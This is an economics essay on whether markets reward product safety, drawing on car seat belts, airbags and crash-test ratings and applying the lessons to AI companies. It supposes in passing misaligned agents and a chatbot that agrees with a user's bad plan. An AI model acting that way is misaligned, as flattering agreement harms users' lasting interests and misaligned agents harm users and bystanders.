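# Do Consumer Markets Reward Product Safety? Evidence from Cars, Cigarettes and Social Media, and What It Implies for AI

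## What it means for a market to reward safety

A market rewards safety when a company that makes its product safer ends up better off than if it had not. There are good reasons to expect this, since people do not want to be hurt, can usually buy from someone else, and sue when they are injured. But economists have found many reasons why a market may not reward safety, most of which concern what buyers know when they choose a product. Cars, cigarettes and social media provide decades of evidence on the question. The heads of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies now disagree publicly about whether their market rewards safety.

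In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that AI companies need no industry-wide slowdown because their customers will keep them in check. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, and a misaligned agent pursues something other than what its user wants. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, likens his position to that of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who thinks a company should pause when it finds a product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down. He also wants frontier models to be tested and audited, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs are, and wants the government to block unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should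 block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei grants that regulating products can reduce their benefits and that regulators often lack the information to judge the trade-offs.

Even for one company, the commercial effect of safety is unclear. Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic is under heavy commercial pressure and that "all this safety stuff" makes that pressure harder to bear, Fortune (2026) reported. But a Fortune profile of Anthropic has a section headed "Safety leads to sales". In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) sets out the sceptics' case that companies must outpace their competitors to earn back the more than $7 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects them to spend on scaling AI over five years. The optimists she cites, including President Trump, reply that careless companies face civil or criminal liability. Pressure from courts could work without the pressure from customers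 that Zuckerberg's argument relies on, and vice versa.

### Sales, price and profit

The claim that safety pays can mean that a safer product sells more units, sells for a higher price, or earns its maker more profit. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others, though people often cite it as if it did.

Metrick and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Price Versus Quantity*, show that the first two can differ greatly. They compared the scores of 60 car models from 1994 in a buyers' guide, out of 190 points, with each model's US sales and estimated dealer markup. Each extra point was associated with about 3,410 more cars sold. A typical difference between models (one standard deviation, or nine points) was associated with about 30,000 more, a large difference given median sales of about 75,000. The markup had no significant relation to the score. They found the same pattern among 982 mutual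 funds, where better past returns attracted more money but were not associated with higher sales charges.

Their explanation is that some buyers can recognise quality and others cannot. Rival sellers may then do best by charging the same price, and the better one attracts the informed buyers. Quality is then rewarded through extra sales, which a study of markups alone would miss. But the sales figures do not establish a profit, since the study has no data on what the better cars cost to design and build. The score also combines nineteen categories of quality, and a comparison across models cannot rule out that big sellers have more to spend on good design.

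### When a safer product pays

A small model helps to keep these things apart. Let d be the true fall in the buyer's own risk, V the money value of the harm, and a the share of d that the buyer sees, believes and weighs when choosing. The buyer then values the improvement at a × d × V. Let L be the legal damages and penalties that the firm avoids by being safer, and c the cost of the improvement, with all of these counted per unit sold. The firm gains if

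a × d × V + L > c.

Where the harm is death, V is what economists call the value of a statistical life: the money people trade for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 10,000 people each give up $1,000 to cut their own risk by 1 in 10,000, they pay $10 million between them and can expect one death fewer, so V is $10 million. (Nobody is naming a price for certain death.)

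Suppose a device costs the maker $300 and cuts the buyer's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. If V is $10 million, the device is worth $1,000 to a fully informed buyer. Leaving the law aside, it sells only if a is above 0.3. At a = 0.2, the buyer will pay $200, and the maker loses $100 on every device unless fitting it saves at least that much in expected damages. At a = 0.5, the buyer will pay $500. A maker that charges the full $500 earns a higher margin. One that charges $300 earns nothing on the device but sells more cars, because buyers pay $200 less for it than they are willing to. The model can therefore show whether there is a gain, but not who gets it. If every rival fits the same device, competition may lower the price enough that buyers get most of the gain.

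The cost c includes parts, labour and any revenue the firm loses because people use the safer product less. For products funded by advertising, this lost revenue can be most of c, even when an engineer can make the change in an afternoon.

Harm to others, meaning people who neither buy nor use the product, is not part of a × d × V. If the $300 device also spared pedestrians a risk worth another $1,000, the buyer would value it no more than before. The pedestrians' $1,000 would affect the firm only through L, if the law makes the firm pay, or through reputation, if buyers avoid a maker whose products hurt strangers. This is a gap in Zuckerberg's argument, because a user whose agent does exactly what he asks at somebody else's expense has no complaint that would lead him to switch to a competitor.

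The law can also, in principle, make up for a low value of a. Under strict liability, a producer pays for the harm its defective product does, whether or not it was careless, so it bears the loss that buyers failed to take into account. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, a theoretical paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that when buyers underestimate their losses, strict liability leads firms to choose the right level of accident risk, with or without market power. However, firms with market power sell too little under strict liability. If their market power is large enough, a negligence rule does better, under which buyers bear the losses that remain once the firm has taken proper care.

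### Why buyers see only part of the benefit

Much of the economics of safety is about what pushes a below 1. The simplest cause is that buyers may learn nothing about a product's safety by using it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, recount the usual classification, in which shoppers can judge clothes by inspecting them and wine by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the standard example, because a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part. Crash protection is similar. A driver who never crashes learns nothing about it, and one who does crash cannot tell how he would have fared in another car.

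Competition can still keep sellers of credence goods honest under certain conditions, according to Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. One condition is that the buyer can verify what the seller did, or that a liability rule protects him from getting too little. Every model they reviewed assumed one or the other. That seems important for any claim that markets can provide safety unaided, since even the favourable results assume some inspection or law.

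Hidden quality does further damage because buyers know they cannot see it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, made this argument with used cars, and Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, illustrates it with numbers. Buyers value a good used car at $2,000 and a bad one (a lemon) at $1,000. Owners would sell them for $1,600 and $800. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will pay only the average value. If 40 percent of the cars are lemons, that average is $1,600, just enough to keep the good cars on sale. If half are lemons, it is $1,500, and the owners of good cars keep them, even though buyers value each one at $400 more than its owner does. Only lemons are then sold, and the price falls to $1,000 or less. In Akerlof's example, where quality is spread evenly from worthless to excellent, no car sells at any price.

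A manufacturer faces a version of this problem when deciding what to build. If buyers judge all cars by the average, a maker who fits the $300 device raises that average a little and shares the benefit with every rival. In Akerlof's words, the returns to quality "accrue mainly to the entire group". He lists several institutions that counteract this, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Guarantees and brand names are rather poorly suited to safety. Under a guarantee, a seller can replace a faulty product but cannot undo a death. A brand name lets customers retaliate by buying elsewhere next time, but only if they know the product was at fault.

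### Why safe sellers may keep quiet

There is a strong theoretical argument that makers of safe products will prove their products are safe. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace it to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. Suppose sellers can reveal their quality truthfully and at no cost. The best seller will do so to stand out. Buyers then expect less of the sellers who haven't disclosed, which gives the second-best seller a reason to disclose, then the third, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked, *a* would rise towards 1 without government help.

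Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, and several of them look doubtful for safety. One is that sellers can prove quality for free. In an example from Autor, an appraisal costs $5,000, so only paintings worth at least $10,000 to their owners get appraised, and the rest find no buyers. Another is that customers notice when a seller discloses nothing and assume the worst, which they often fail to do. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants usually haven't shown their hygiene reports until regulation required it. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that after Maricopa County in Arizona made hygiene grades voluntary in 2011, only 58 percent of inspections led to a grade posted online. Among A-grade restaurants, the best were less likely to post than the weaker ones, perhaps because they thought a good restaurant need not advertise its hygiene.

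Sellers may also benefit collectively from saying nothing about quality. Hotz and Xiao show that better information can make buyers more sensitive to price, so that both good and bad firms earn less by revealing their quality, even when revealing it is free. Some facts frighten customers away from the whole industry, which is how Dranove and Jin explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand did less of it. Airlines avoided reminding customers of danger too, although flying is much safer than smoking. Fortune (2026) describes advertisements that left out mountains, night flights and maintenance work because each might remind people of crashes. Pan Am was an exception and promoted its security through the 1980s, until a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert told the magazine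 that this disaster finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe".

Mandatory disclosure can discourage sellers from studying their own products. Dranove and Jin point out that a drug company may study side effects less if it must publish everything it learns about them. A rule meant to raise *a* can therefore leave everyone knowing less about *d*.

### Which buyers, and at which moment

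A buyer can know about a risk and still give it little weight. Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, observed that seat belts were highly effective but that fewer than 20 percent of people in cars wore them, though the belts were already installed and took only seconds to fasten. Some of those who went without must have misjudged the danger, and Arnould and Grabowski looked to poor information and harm to others as explanations. Others may have had a self-control problem, a gap between what a person chooses in the moment and what the same person would choose on reflection. Usage figures cannot separate these two explanations, but the remedies differ, since a leaflet might help people who misjudge the danger and would do little for people with a self-control problem. A self-control problem also makes it unclear whether the market should follow the valuation a person acts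 on when buying or the one they hold on reflection. People who foresee their own weakness may pay for a product that restrains them, so self-control problems could either raise or lower sales of safer products.

The economist Michael Spence pointed out in the 1970s that a firm chooses quality based on its marginal buyers, who are nearly indifferent between it and another seller, rather than its average buyer. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) applies this point to car safety. Loyal customers may care a great deal about safety, but a small change in it won't alter which car they buy, so the firm gains little by responding to their preferences. The paper's simulations suggest that finer crash ratings would reduce deaths by 7.4 percent.

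Suppose a maker has 100 customers. Eighty are loyal and value the $300 device at its full $1,000, and twenty are marginal and would pay only $200 for it. The average valuation is $840, so fitting the device to every car would be worth the cost. But a maker that charges one price and wants to keep all 100 customers can raise that price by only $200, which is less than the device costs, so it leaves the device out. Raising the price further would lose the twenty, which is worthwhile only if the maker earns little on them. If the marginal buyers are instead the anxious ones, firms may spend more on safety than their customers as a whole would want. The a that matters for a firm's decision is therefore that of the customers it might win or lose, and surveys of what the public wants from a product can be a poor guide to it.

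### Safety from injury and wellbeing

The harm discussed so far, death in a crash, is among the easiest to measure because it happens at a known time, somebody records it, and engineers can reproduce the crash with a dummy. Estimating d still takes care, because cautious drivers may favour well-rated cars and make them look safer than they are. Liu and colleagues therefore had to separate the protection a car gives from the habits of the people who choose it. They cite an earlier finding that drunk drivers are 13 times more likely to be involved in fatal accidents.

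Wellbeing, meaning how a person's life goes over months and years, is a harder case for nearly every term of the model. A product's effects on sleep, mood, friendships or judgement build up slowly and have many other causes, so users can rarely trace them to the product, and researchers struggle to estimate d. There is no equivalent of a crash test. V is uncertain too, because researchers can seldom observe people trading money for a small change in loneliness. And c is often larger, because the change that would help the user may be to use the product less.

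Zuckerberg's argument is therefore most plausible for AI failures that users notice quickly, such as an agent booking the wrong flight. It is weaker for wellbeing-oriented AI, meaning AI designed to serve users' lasting interests even when that reduces use or immediate approval. A chatbot that agrees with a user's bad plan has done what the user asked, so the user may well return the next day.

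## Car safety features that buyers could take or leave

Car makers have sold safety features as optional extras since the 1940s, and their sales records are some of the most direct evidence on whether people will pay for safety. For decades, many in the industry believed that "safety doesn't sell". The saying comes mostly from the experience of Ford, which built its advertising for its 1956 models around safety and dropped the theme within months.

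### Ford's 1956 campaign

Ford already had reason to worry, because Nash, a smaller American maker, had put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that many drivers of the time thought it was safer to be thrown clear of a crash, although researchers at Cornell University had found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Others feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car, which was a danger in about one in 200 injury crashes. Ford compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 similar ones without, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60 percent. In the model above, d was large and a was small.

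Ford called its new features "Lifeguard" design. All its 1956 cars had stronger door latches, a deep-dish steering wheel and a mirror less likely to shatter. Seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors were optional, at $25 for both or $16 for the padding alone, and Ford supplied them at cost. Ford did not make belts standard because five per car would have cost it more than $37.5 million and the public had not learned to use them. It raised its advertising budget by 30 percent, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of that for safety.

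Ford's safety options sold well. Buyers ordered padding on 45 percent of 1956 Fords. Ronan puts seat belts at 11.2 percent but also gives Ford's own figure of one in seven. By comparison, only 6 percent of buyers had ordered tinted glass, 4 percent power steering and 25 percent an automatic transmission in the first year each was offered. The belt figures may understate demand, because Ford ran short of belts. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, told Congress that the company suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to selling 50 a month.

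However, a $16 option sold at cost can be popular without earning its maker a profit. The belts also sold much worse than the padding. At Ford's list prices, adding belts to an order for padding cost only $9 more, yet at least two-thirds of the people who bought padding didn't add them. (Ronan also gives a price of about $30 for an installed pair, and at that price cost may explain more of the difference.) Unlike padding, belts had to be fastened on every trip, and the belts of the time could stain summer clothes.

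It is harder to tell whether the campaign sold cars. Ford's share of US registrations rose from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while the share of General Motors (GM) stayed at 50.8 percent. Ronan reports that factory sales fell in 1956 by 26.6 percent across the industry and 25.5 percent at Ford, though his unit totals elsewhere imply an industry fall of only about 15 percent. There is no sign that buyers left Ford, but a gain of 0.8 percentage points is weak evidence that safety attracted them. Ford's share was higher both in 1954, at about 31 percent, and in 1957, at 30.4 percent, after the company had gone back to advertising style and speed.

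GM had restyled its Chevrolets for 1956 while Ford had hardly altered its cars, which probably hurt Ford. GM also began offering seat belts within months, so comparing the two companies' market shares would miss any benefit that safety brought to both.

Some Ford officials believed the safety theme had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected. This number may come from a questionnaire in which 14 percent of 1956 buyers gave safety as their main reason for choosing a Ford, since 14 percent of the Ford Division's 1.47 million customers is about 206,000. If so, it includes people who liked the safety features but would have bought a Ford anyway.

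Chevrolet pulled ahead of Ford in late December 1955, and in late January Ford's top management ordered its publicists to play safety down. By late summer Ford's advertisements no longer mentioned it. Ford executives attributed the change to falling sales. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate whose 1965 book attacked the car industry, claimed instead that a GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales in December to object to the campaign, and that others appealed to senior Ford men who had once worked for GM. They allegedly complained that talk of crashes spoiled the pleasure of driving and so hurt every car maker. Dranove and Jin attributed a similar motive for silence to cigarette makers. GM could have had this motive even if safety was selling Fords.

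Ronan takes this story from Nader and other industry critics, and he relies on Nader even for the Ford press release on option sales. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, gives a plainer account, in which Chevrolet outsold Ford early in the model year and Ford quietly changed its theme. Neither historian was disinterested. Ronan wrote for the federal road safety agency. Albaum had spent eighteen years on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded body that tests and rates cars, and it supported his study.

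The 1956 figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that buyers rejected safety, but they don't show that Ford made money from it. Ronan argues that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. That death toll seems much too high, because it relies on Ford's estimate that belts in every car would halve the number of deaths, which could only happen if most people wore them. Arnould and Grabowski found that most people did not, even when their cars had belts.

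### Airbags as an optional extra

Airbags avoid this problem because they inflate in a crash without the driver having to do anything. In 1970 GM told regulators that all its cars would have them by 1975. The later history appears in *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, part of a 1982 background paper from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In 1973 GM cut the number of cars with airbags it planned to build for the 1974 and 1975 model years from 1 million to 150,000. It built about 10,000 in the 1974 to 1976 model years, all of them large cars, and then stopped, citing a lack of demand. GM officials later acknowledged that the company's failure to promote airbags was part of the reason.

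Price was another problem. GM charged between $225 and $315 for its airbag system, which its dealers thought was too much for most buyers, according to Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004), in *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation*. GM said it was losing $250 on every system it sold. John DeLorean, a former GM executive, replied that the company's usual costing method would have produced a price of about $100. The timing was also poor, since the oil crisis had cut sales of large cars. Booz Allen Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983), which drew on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers, concluded that sellers would first have to calm the fears and doubts that let people dismiss airbags as poor value.

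Mercedes-Benz tried again in the 1984 model year with an $800 to $900 driver's airbag, which was selling out by that July. Ford followed with an $815 driver's airbag for the Tempo and the Mercury Topaz, two of its cheapest cars. Albaum reports that Ford had sold 455 Tempos and 294 Topazes with airbags by February 1987. A sales push raised the totals to 1,014 and 439 by the start of May, and that month Ford temporarily cut the price to $295. Abeles and colleagues give a much higher figure, 10,000 to 12,000 for the first year, perhaps because they count a different period or different buyers. Both figures are well below the roughly 17,500 the IIHS had expected for 1986.

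Mercedes and Ford charged about the same for an airbag, so price alone cannot explain why one sold out and the other struggled. Mercedes buyers were presumably richer, and $800 was a smaller part of what they were spending. Mercedes also put the airbag at the centre of its advertising, with a 1984 television commercial that showed one inflating in slow motion. Ford launched its airbag mid-season with no advertising, and its dealers had to place a special order for each car and seemed to dislike the idea.

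| Option | Price at the time | How the maker sold it | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford padding, 1956 | $16 | National advertising | 45% of Fords |
| Ford seat belts, 1956 | $25 with padding | National advertising, short supply | 11–14% of Fords |
| GM airbags, 1974–76 | $225–315 | Little promotion, large cars only | About 10,000 cars |
| Mercedes driver's airbag, 1984 | $800–900 | Central to its advertising | Sold out |
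| Ford driver's airbag, 1986–87 | $815, later $295 | No advertising at launch, special order | 749 cars by February 1987 |

The cases differ in so many ways that I don't think anyone could say how much each difference mattered. But the failures at GM and Ford are weak evidence that buyers put little value on airbags, since many of those buyers faced a high price, a reluctant dealer or a device they did not understand.

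A feature that would succeed as standard equipment might also fail as an option because its cost, c, falls steeply as more cars get it. Engineers working for the federal government took airbag systems apart to estimate what they should cost the consumer. For the Ford Tempo, their estimate was $815 if Ford made 25,000 a year and $258 if it made 350,000. At those estimates, a maker that tests demand with a small production run has to charge about three times what the feature would cost if every car had it, and may wrongly conclude that nobody wants it.

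### Features that spread without a US mandate

Some safety features spread in the United States before any rule required them, including anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. Abeles and colleagues studied the list prices of base models from 1988 to 1998, in 2002 dollars. A model's price rose by an average of $606 in years when its maker added neither airbags nor anti-lock brakes, $1,045 when the maker made anti-lock brakes standard, and $861 when it made a driver's airbag standard. Makers apparently thought buyers would pay about $440 more for the brakes, which is less than the $500 to $1,000 or more that the brakes reportedly cost. The $440 figure does not account for other changes to the car in the same year.

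Side airbags also appeared before any US rule required them. Another federal cost study, from 2000, estimated a consumer price of $730 for the airbags in a BMW 5-Series, which included side and head airbags, compared with roughly $350 to $370 for those in three cars with more basic systems. BMW was evidently willing to spend the money. But Albaum notes that makers developed voluntary standards for side airbags in response to hints from regulators, so the threat of regulation played some part in their spread.

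Front airbags spread quickly in Canada, Australia and much of Europe. Albaum attributes this to customer demand, which he thinks followed from good experience with airbags in the United States. If he is right, buyers abroad benefited from a crash record, and probably from lower production costs, that American regulation had helped to create. But the 1984 federal rule in the United States allowed automatic seat belts as an alternative to airbags, and Albaum disagrees with the economists Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston about whether the rule or the market was responsible for the spread of airbags there.

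Volvo is the usual example of a company that has prospered by selling safety, but its record with airbags was weaker than its reputation suggests. It announced an optional driver's airbag for 1983, at $900 to $1,000, but never sold it, although it later promised airbags in all its models by the 1989 model year. A maker with a small share of the market can also do well by attracting the minority of buyers who care most about safety, so Volvo's success may be weak evidence of how much the marginal buyer of a Ford or a Chevrolet valued it.

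Buyers' tastes can also change. In polls that Abeles and colleagues collected, fewer than 10 percent of people in the 1980s named safety as the quality they valued most in a car, compared with about a third in the later 1990s. Some of this increase may be due to differences between the polls, since the earlier ones covered new-car buyers and came from a different firm. Abeles and colleagues think that concern about safety helped to sell airbags, and that seeing airbags in showrooms also made people more interested in safety.

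### What car prices reveal

In a hedonic price study, economists estimate what people pay for a feature even when it isn't sold separately. They compare the prices of many cars, adjust for differences such as size, age and other equipment, and see how much more people pay for cars with the feature. Dividing the extra price by the reduction in the risk of death gives an estimate of the value of a statistical life. Suppose an airbag cuts a driver's risk of death by 20 in a million each year, and the car will last another ten years. The total reduction is 200 in a million, or 0.0002. If the airbag adds $2,000 to the price, the implied value of a statistical life is $2,000 / 0.0002 = $10 million.

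In the model above, however, the buyer pays a × d × V, so dividing by d gives a × V rather than V. A low estimate might mean that people put a low value on reducing their risk, or that they don't believe the airbag works. This ambiguity matters to a government that wants to know V, but less to a car maker, which can only charge for the protection that buyers believe in.

A bigger difficulty is that cars with airbags tend to be better in other ways. In the data assembled for *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2012), cars with a driver's airbag weighed about 94 pounds more than other cars and were 22 percentage points more likely to have anti-lock brakes. Simply comparing cars with and without airbags would count the value of these other differences as part of the airbag's value.

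Rohlfs and colleagues avoided much of this by comparing used cars of the same model built shortly before and shortly after the maker added airbags. They took prices from two trade guides and deaths from the federal record of fatal crashes. As a check, they tested whether a driver's airbag appeared to save passengers, which it should not. It did not when they included a full set of controls, which suggests that they had isolated the airbag's own effect. Driver's airbags prevented roughly 20 deaths a year per million vehicles, and passenger airbags roughly 4.

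In 1991, a driver's airbag added between $2,000 and $8,000 to the price of a used car, in 2010 dollars. This premium fell every year and was negative by the early 2000s. It appeared only when the researchers looked at each year separately. Averaged over all years, used-car prices showed no jump when a model gained airbags. The researchers' explanation is that the keenest buyers set the price while airbags were rare, and less keen buyers set it as airbags became common. The change in price over time therefore shows how much different buyers were willing to pay.

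For the median buyer, the implied value of a statistical life was between $6.6 million and $13.0 million, depending on the price guide and the controls. It was between about $8 million and $17 million at the 75th percentile, and between -$9.6 million and $2.9 million at the 25th. The negative values suggest that some buyers wanted a discount to accept an airbag. These estimates are imprecise, and only two of the four for the median buyer were statistically significant at the usual level.

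I am especially cautious about the negative values. The method assumes that opinions of airbags stayed roughly constant, but in 1996 and 1997 the press reported that airbags could endanger young children and shorter drivers. In a 1997 survey cited by Rohlfs and colleagues, 26 percent of people said their view of airbags had become less favourable over three years, and 19 percent said it had become more favourable. Some of the fall in price may therefore reflect people changing their minds about airbags, rather than a different group of buyers setting the price.

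The median buyer paid roughly as much for a passenger airbag as for a driver's airbag, although it prevented only about a fifth as many deaths, presumably because the passenger seat is often empty. The implied value of a statistical life was between $15 million and $115 million. Buyers were probably paying for an airbag in each seat without working out how much good it would do, since it seems unlikely that they valued a passenger's life that much more than a driver's. For passenger airbags, a may well have been above 1.

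Two of the federal cost estimates put a pair of front airbags at roughly $500 to $740 in 2010 dollars, if made in large numbers. The median buyer was paying at least $1,100 for the driver's airbag alone, so airbags were worth the cost to that buyer. For a buyer at the 25th percentile, estimates of the driver's airbag's value ran from minus $1,146 to plus $386. A company whose marginal buyers resembled the one at the 25th percentile could have lost money by putting airbags in every car, even though most of its customers would have been happy to pay for them.

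### Surveys against purchases

Surveys usually suggest more demand for safety than sales do. In 1975 GM presented a telephone survey of 475 people who had bought full-size Oldsmobiles, which offered airbags as an option. According to Albaum, 57 percent thought airbags would be beneficial if every car had them, but only 3 percent had bought one. A person can think airbags are a good idea and still not want to spend $300 on one. About a third were interested at $100, while 1 percent had a great deal of interest at $300. GM was arguing against an airbag requirement at the time, so it had a reason to present demand as weak. But 32 percent of the buyers had not known about the option, which supports the view that GM promoted it badly.

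In a federal survey in early 1986, a third of respondents said they would pay as much for airbags as for a car radio and cassette player, which was close to the government's estimate of what airbags would cost. A much smaller share of Ford's buyers chose airbags over the following year. The IIHS had expected Ford to sell about 350,000 Tempos and Topazes in 1986, so 749 airbags would be about 0.2 percent of a year's sales, and even the higher count of 10,000 to 12,000 would be about 3 percent. The comparison is imperfect because Ford charged more than twice the survey price for most of that time. By 1992, 44 percent of consumers told pollsters they would pay an extra $500 for an airbag, up from 29 percent in 1990. Because such answers can change this much in two years, they seem a poor basis for planning a car that will be on sale for several years.

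Survey answers also depend on who is asked. At the Chicago car show, 31 percent of visitors who said they would like to buy a 1956 Ford gave safety as their major reason, compared with 14 percent of people who bought one.

### Safety sold in a package

Sales figures can also overstate demand for safety. By the early 1980s, close to half a million cars in the United States had seat belts that fastened themselves, almost all of them Volkswagen Rabbits and Chevrolet Chevettes. But the belts came in option packages, and *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt* describes Volkswagen's as a luxury package so expensive that few people were likely to buy it for the belts. Owners had disconnected an estimated 22 percent of the belts.

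Carmakers still sell safety features as options. In *Safety Is Not for Sale* (June 2026), the National Consumers League, an advocacy group, complains that safety systems often come only on luxury versions of a car or in packages with moonroofs, leather upholstery and heated seats. It cites a 2020 analysis by Consumer Reports and says the packages cost from a few hundred to thousands of dollars. By the group's figures, forward collision warning combined with automatic emergency braking reduces injuries from front-to-rear crashes by 56 percent.

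Selling a safety device only as part of a package can hide demand for it. Suppose the maker sells the earlier device, which costs $300 to make and is worth $500 to a buyer, only with leather seats and a moonroof, for $2,300 in total. The buyer would pay $800 for the seats and moonroof, so the package is worth $1,300 to him and he turns it down. The maker then records him as a customer who did not want the safety device, although he would have paid more than it cost to make.

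A package can also make safety cheaper. GM priced the driver's airbag on some late-1980s models at $850 alone but about $300 in a package with items such as aluminium wheels or a better stereo, and it also offered a $500 rebate. Ford did something similar with the Tempo. The National Consumers League wants Congress to make companies offer safety systems separately and on every version of a model, with penalties of up to $50,120 per violation. This would help buyers who want the braking system without the moonroof, but a company could comply by offering the system alone at a price few people would pay.

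## Crash-test ratings and car sales

The buyers who turned down an airbag in the 1970s had little more than the maker's word for what it would do. With crash-test ratings, an outside body crashes the car, measures the results and publishes a score. In the model above, this should raise *a*, the share of a car's safety that buyers see, believe and weigh, even if the car stays the same. Researchers can also use the ratings to measure whether visible safety sells cars, by comparing sales of cars that get a good score with sales of cars that narrowly miss one.

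### How a crash becomes a score

The federal road safety regulator and an insurer-funded institute both rate cars in the United States. In 1972, Congress told the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to give buyers comparative information on crash protection. NHTSA set up its New Car Assessment Program in 1978 and published its first results, for 1979 models, according to a 1990s study by the National Academies, which advise the US government. Carmakers have had to print the ratings on the price sticker since September 2007. Since the 2011 model year, NHTSA has also combined the frontal, side and rollover results into one overall score, according to its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Safety Labeling*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began its own frontal crash tests in 1995. The insurers who fund it have an interest in safer cars because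 they pay the claims.

Liu and colleagues describe how the IIHS scores a side impact. A 1,500 kg barrier moving at 50 km/h hits a stationary car with dummies inside. The car's structure is rated "good" if the pillar between the doors ends up at least 12.5 cm from the centre line of the driver's seat, and "acceptable" if the distance is 12.4 cm. The IIHS also uses measurements from the dummies to grade four regions of the body, and each region gets the grade of its worst measurement. A system of demerits then combines the five grades into an overall rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Cars that do well enough across all the tests win a Top Safety Pick award, and the IIHS changes the requirements for it most years.

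A public score overcomes several of the obstacles described in the first section. Buyers can compare crash protection without having to experience a crash, a maker cannot hide a car's poor protection, and a maker that improves its car gets the credit itself.

The National Academies found that shoppers mostly use safety information to choose between particular models, after settling on a type of car and a budget. If so, ratings mainly influence people choosing between close rivals, the marginal buyers whose tastes matter most to a maker. Liu and colleagues found evidence that these buyers respond to the award and ignore the more detailed grades behind it.

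### What an award does for sales

As with airbags, cars that do well in crash tests may also be better in other ways, so their sales alone do not show that buyers care about the rating. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, addressed this by using yearly changes in the IIHS's requirements, which meant a car could lose its Top Safety Pick award without getting any worse. For the 2017 model year, a car could win the award regardless of its headlights. For 2018 the headlights had to be at least acceptable, and for 2019 the car also needed an acceptable grade for protecting the front passenger in one type of frontal crash.

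Duong and Scott used registrations of new vehicles in Texas from 2014 to 2019, covering about 5.3 million sales. To isolate the effect of the award itself, their preferred estimates hold constant the model, its grade in each of eight tests, and anything that affected all of a make's cars in a given city and year. The award raised demand for a model by 11 percent, enough to increase an average model's market share from about 0.60 percent to 0.66 percent.

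As a check, the researchers also graded each car by the requirements of earlier years. These outdated awards had no significant effect on sales, which is consistent with buyers responding to the real award rather than to the kind of car that tends to win it. A simpler comparison that ignored the test grades gave an effect of about 17 percent, so other qualities of the winning cars may explain part of that difference.

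The 11 percent figure is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 25 percent. Duong and Scott also warn that it probably reflects extra promotion of winning cars by dealers and carmakers, as well as consumers' own response to the award. The combined effect is still relevant to a company deciding whether to build a safer car, because the company could advertise the award too, but it would have to pay for the advertising. A rougher analysis of the government's five-star rating found effects of a similar size, though the paper's text and its table disagree about whether they are statistically significant.

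Carmakers publish their list prices before the IIHS announces its awards, so they first benefit from an award through extra sales, much as Metrick and Zeckhauser found for scores in a buyers' guide. Whether they also profit depends on what the safety improvement costs. Liu and colleagues simulated the gain from being recognised as safe over a model's first 24 months on sale, before subtracting development costs. The median gain was $48 million, and the middle half of models ranged from $17 million to $128 million.

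They could not estimate the development costs, but these costs seem important. Models that had just undergone a major redesign newly earned an award 14 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for other models. If most of the cost comes from redesigning the car, the cost per car falls as sales rise, as with airbags, so the same award could be profitable for a popular model but not for one that few people buy.

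The IIHS has also asked dealers about their sales after it published results, and their answers suggest larger effects. In August 2012 the Volvo S60 was one of two models to earn a good rating in a new frontal test. Volvo dealers reported selling 41 percent more S60s in the week after the results than in the week before. In *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, Cicchino (2013) surveyed managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships after the results for small SUVs came out in May 2013. Sales of the Subaru Forester, which did well, rose 14 percent from one week to the next, while sales of the Jeep Patriot, which the IIHS rated poor, fell 2 percent.

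These surveys are much weaker evidence than the Texas data. Car sales vary from week to week for many reasons, some buyers may have bought sooner than planned, and the IIHS has an interest in showing that its ratings matter. Total Subaru sales rose 11 percent in the same week, so either the good publicity helped the whole brand or something else raised sales. When the IIHS first rated crash-prevention systems that September, sales fell the following week at every make it surveyed, including those with the best systems.

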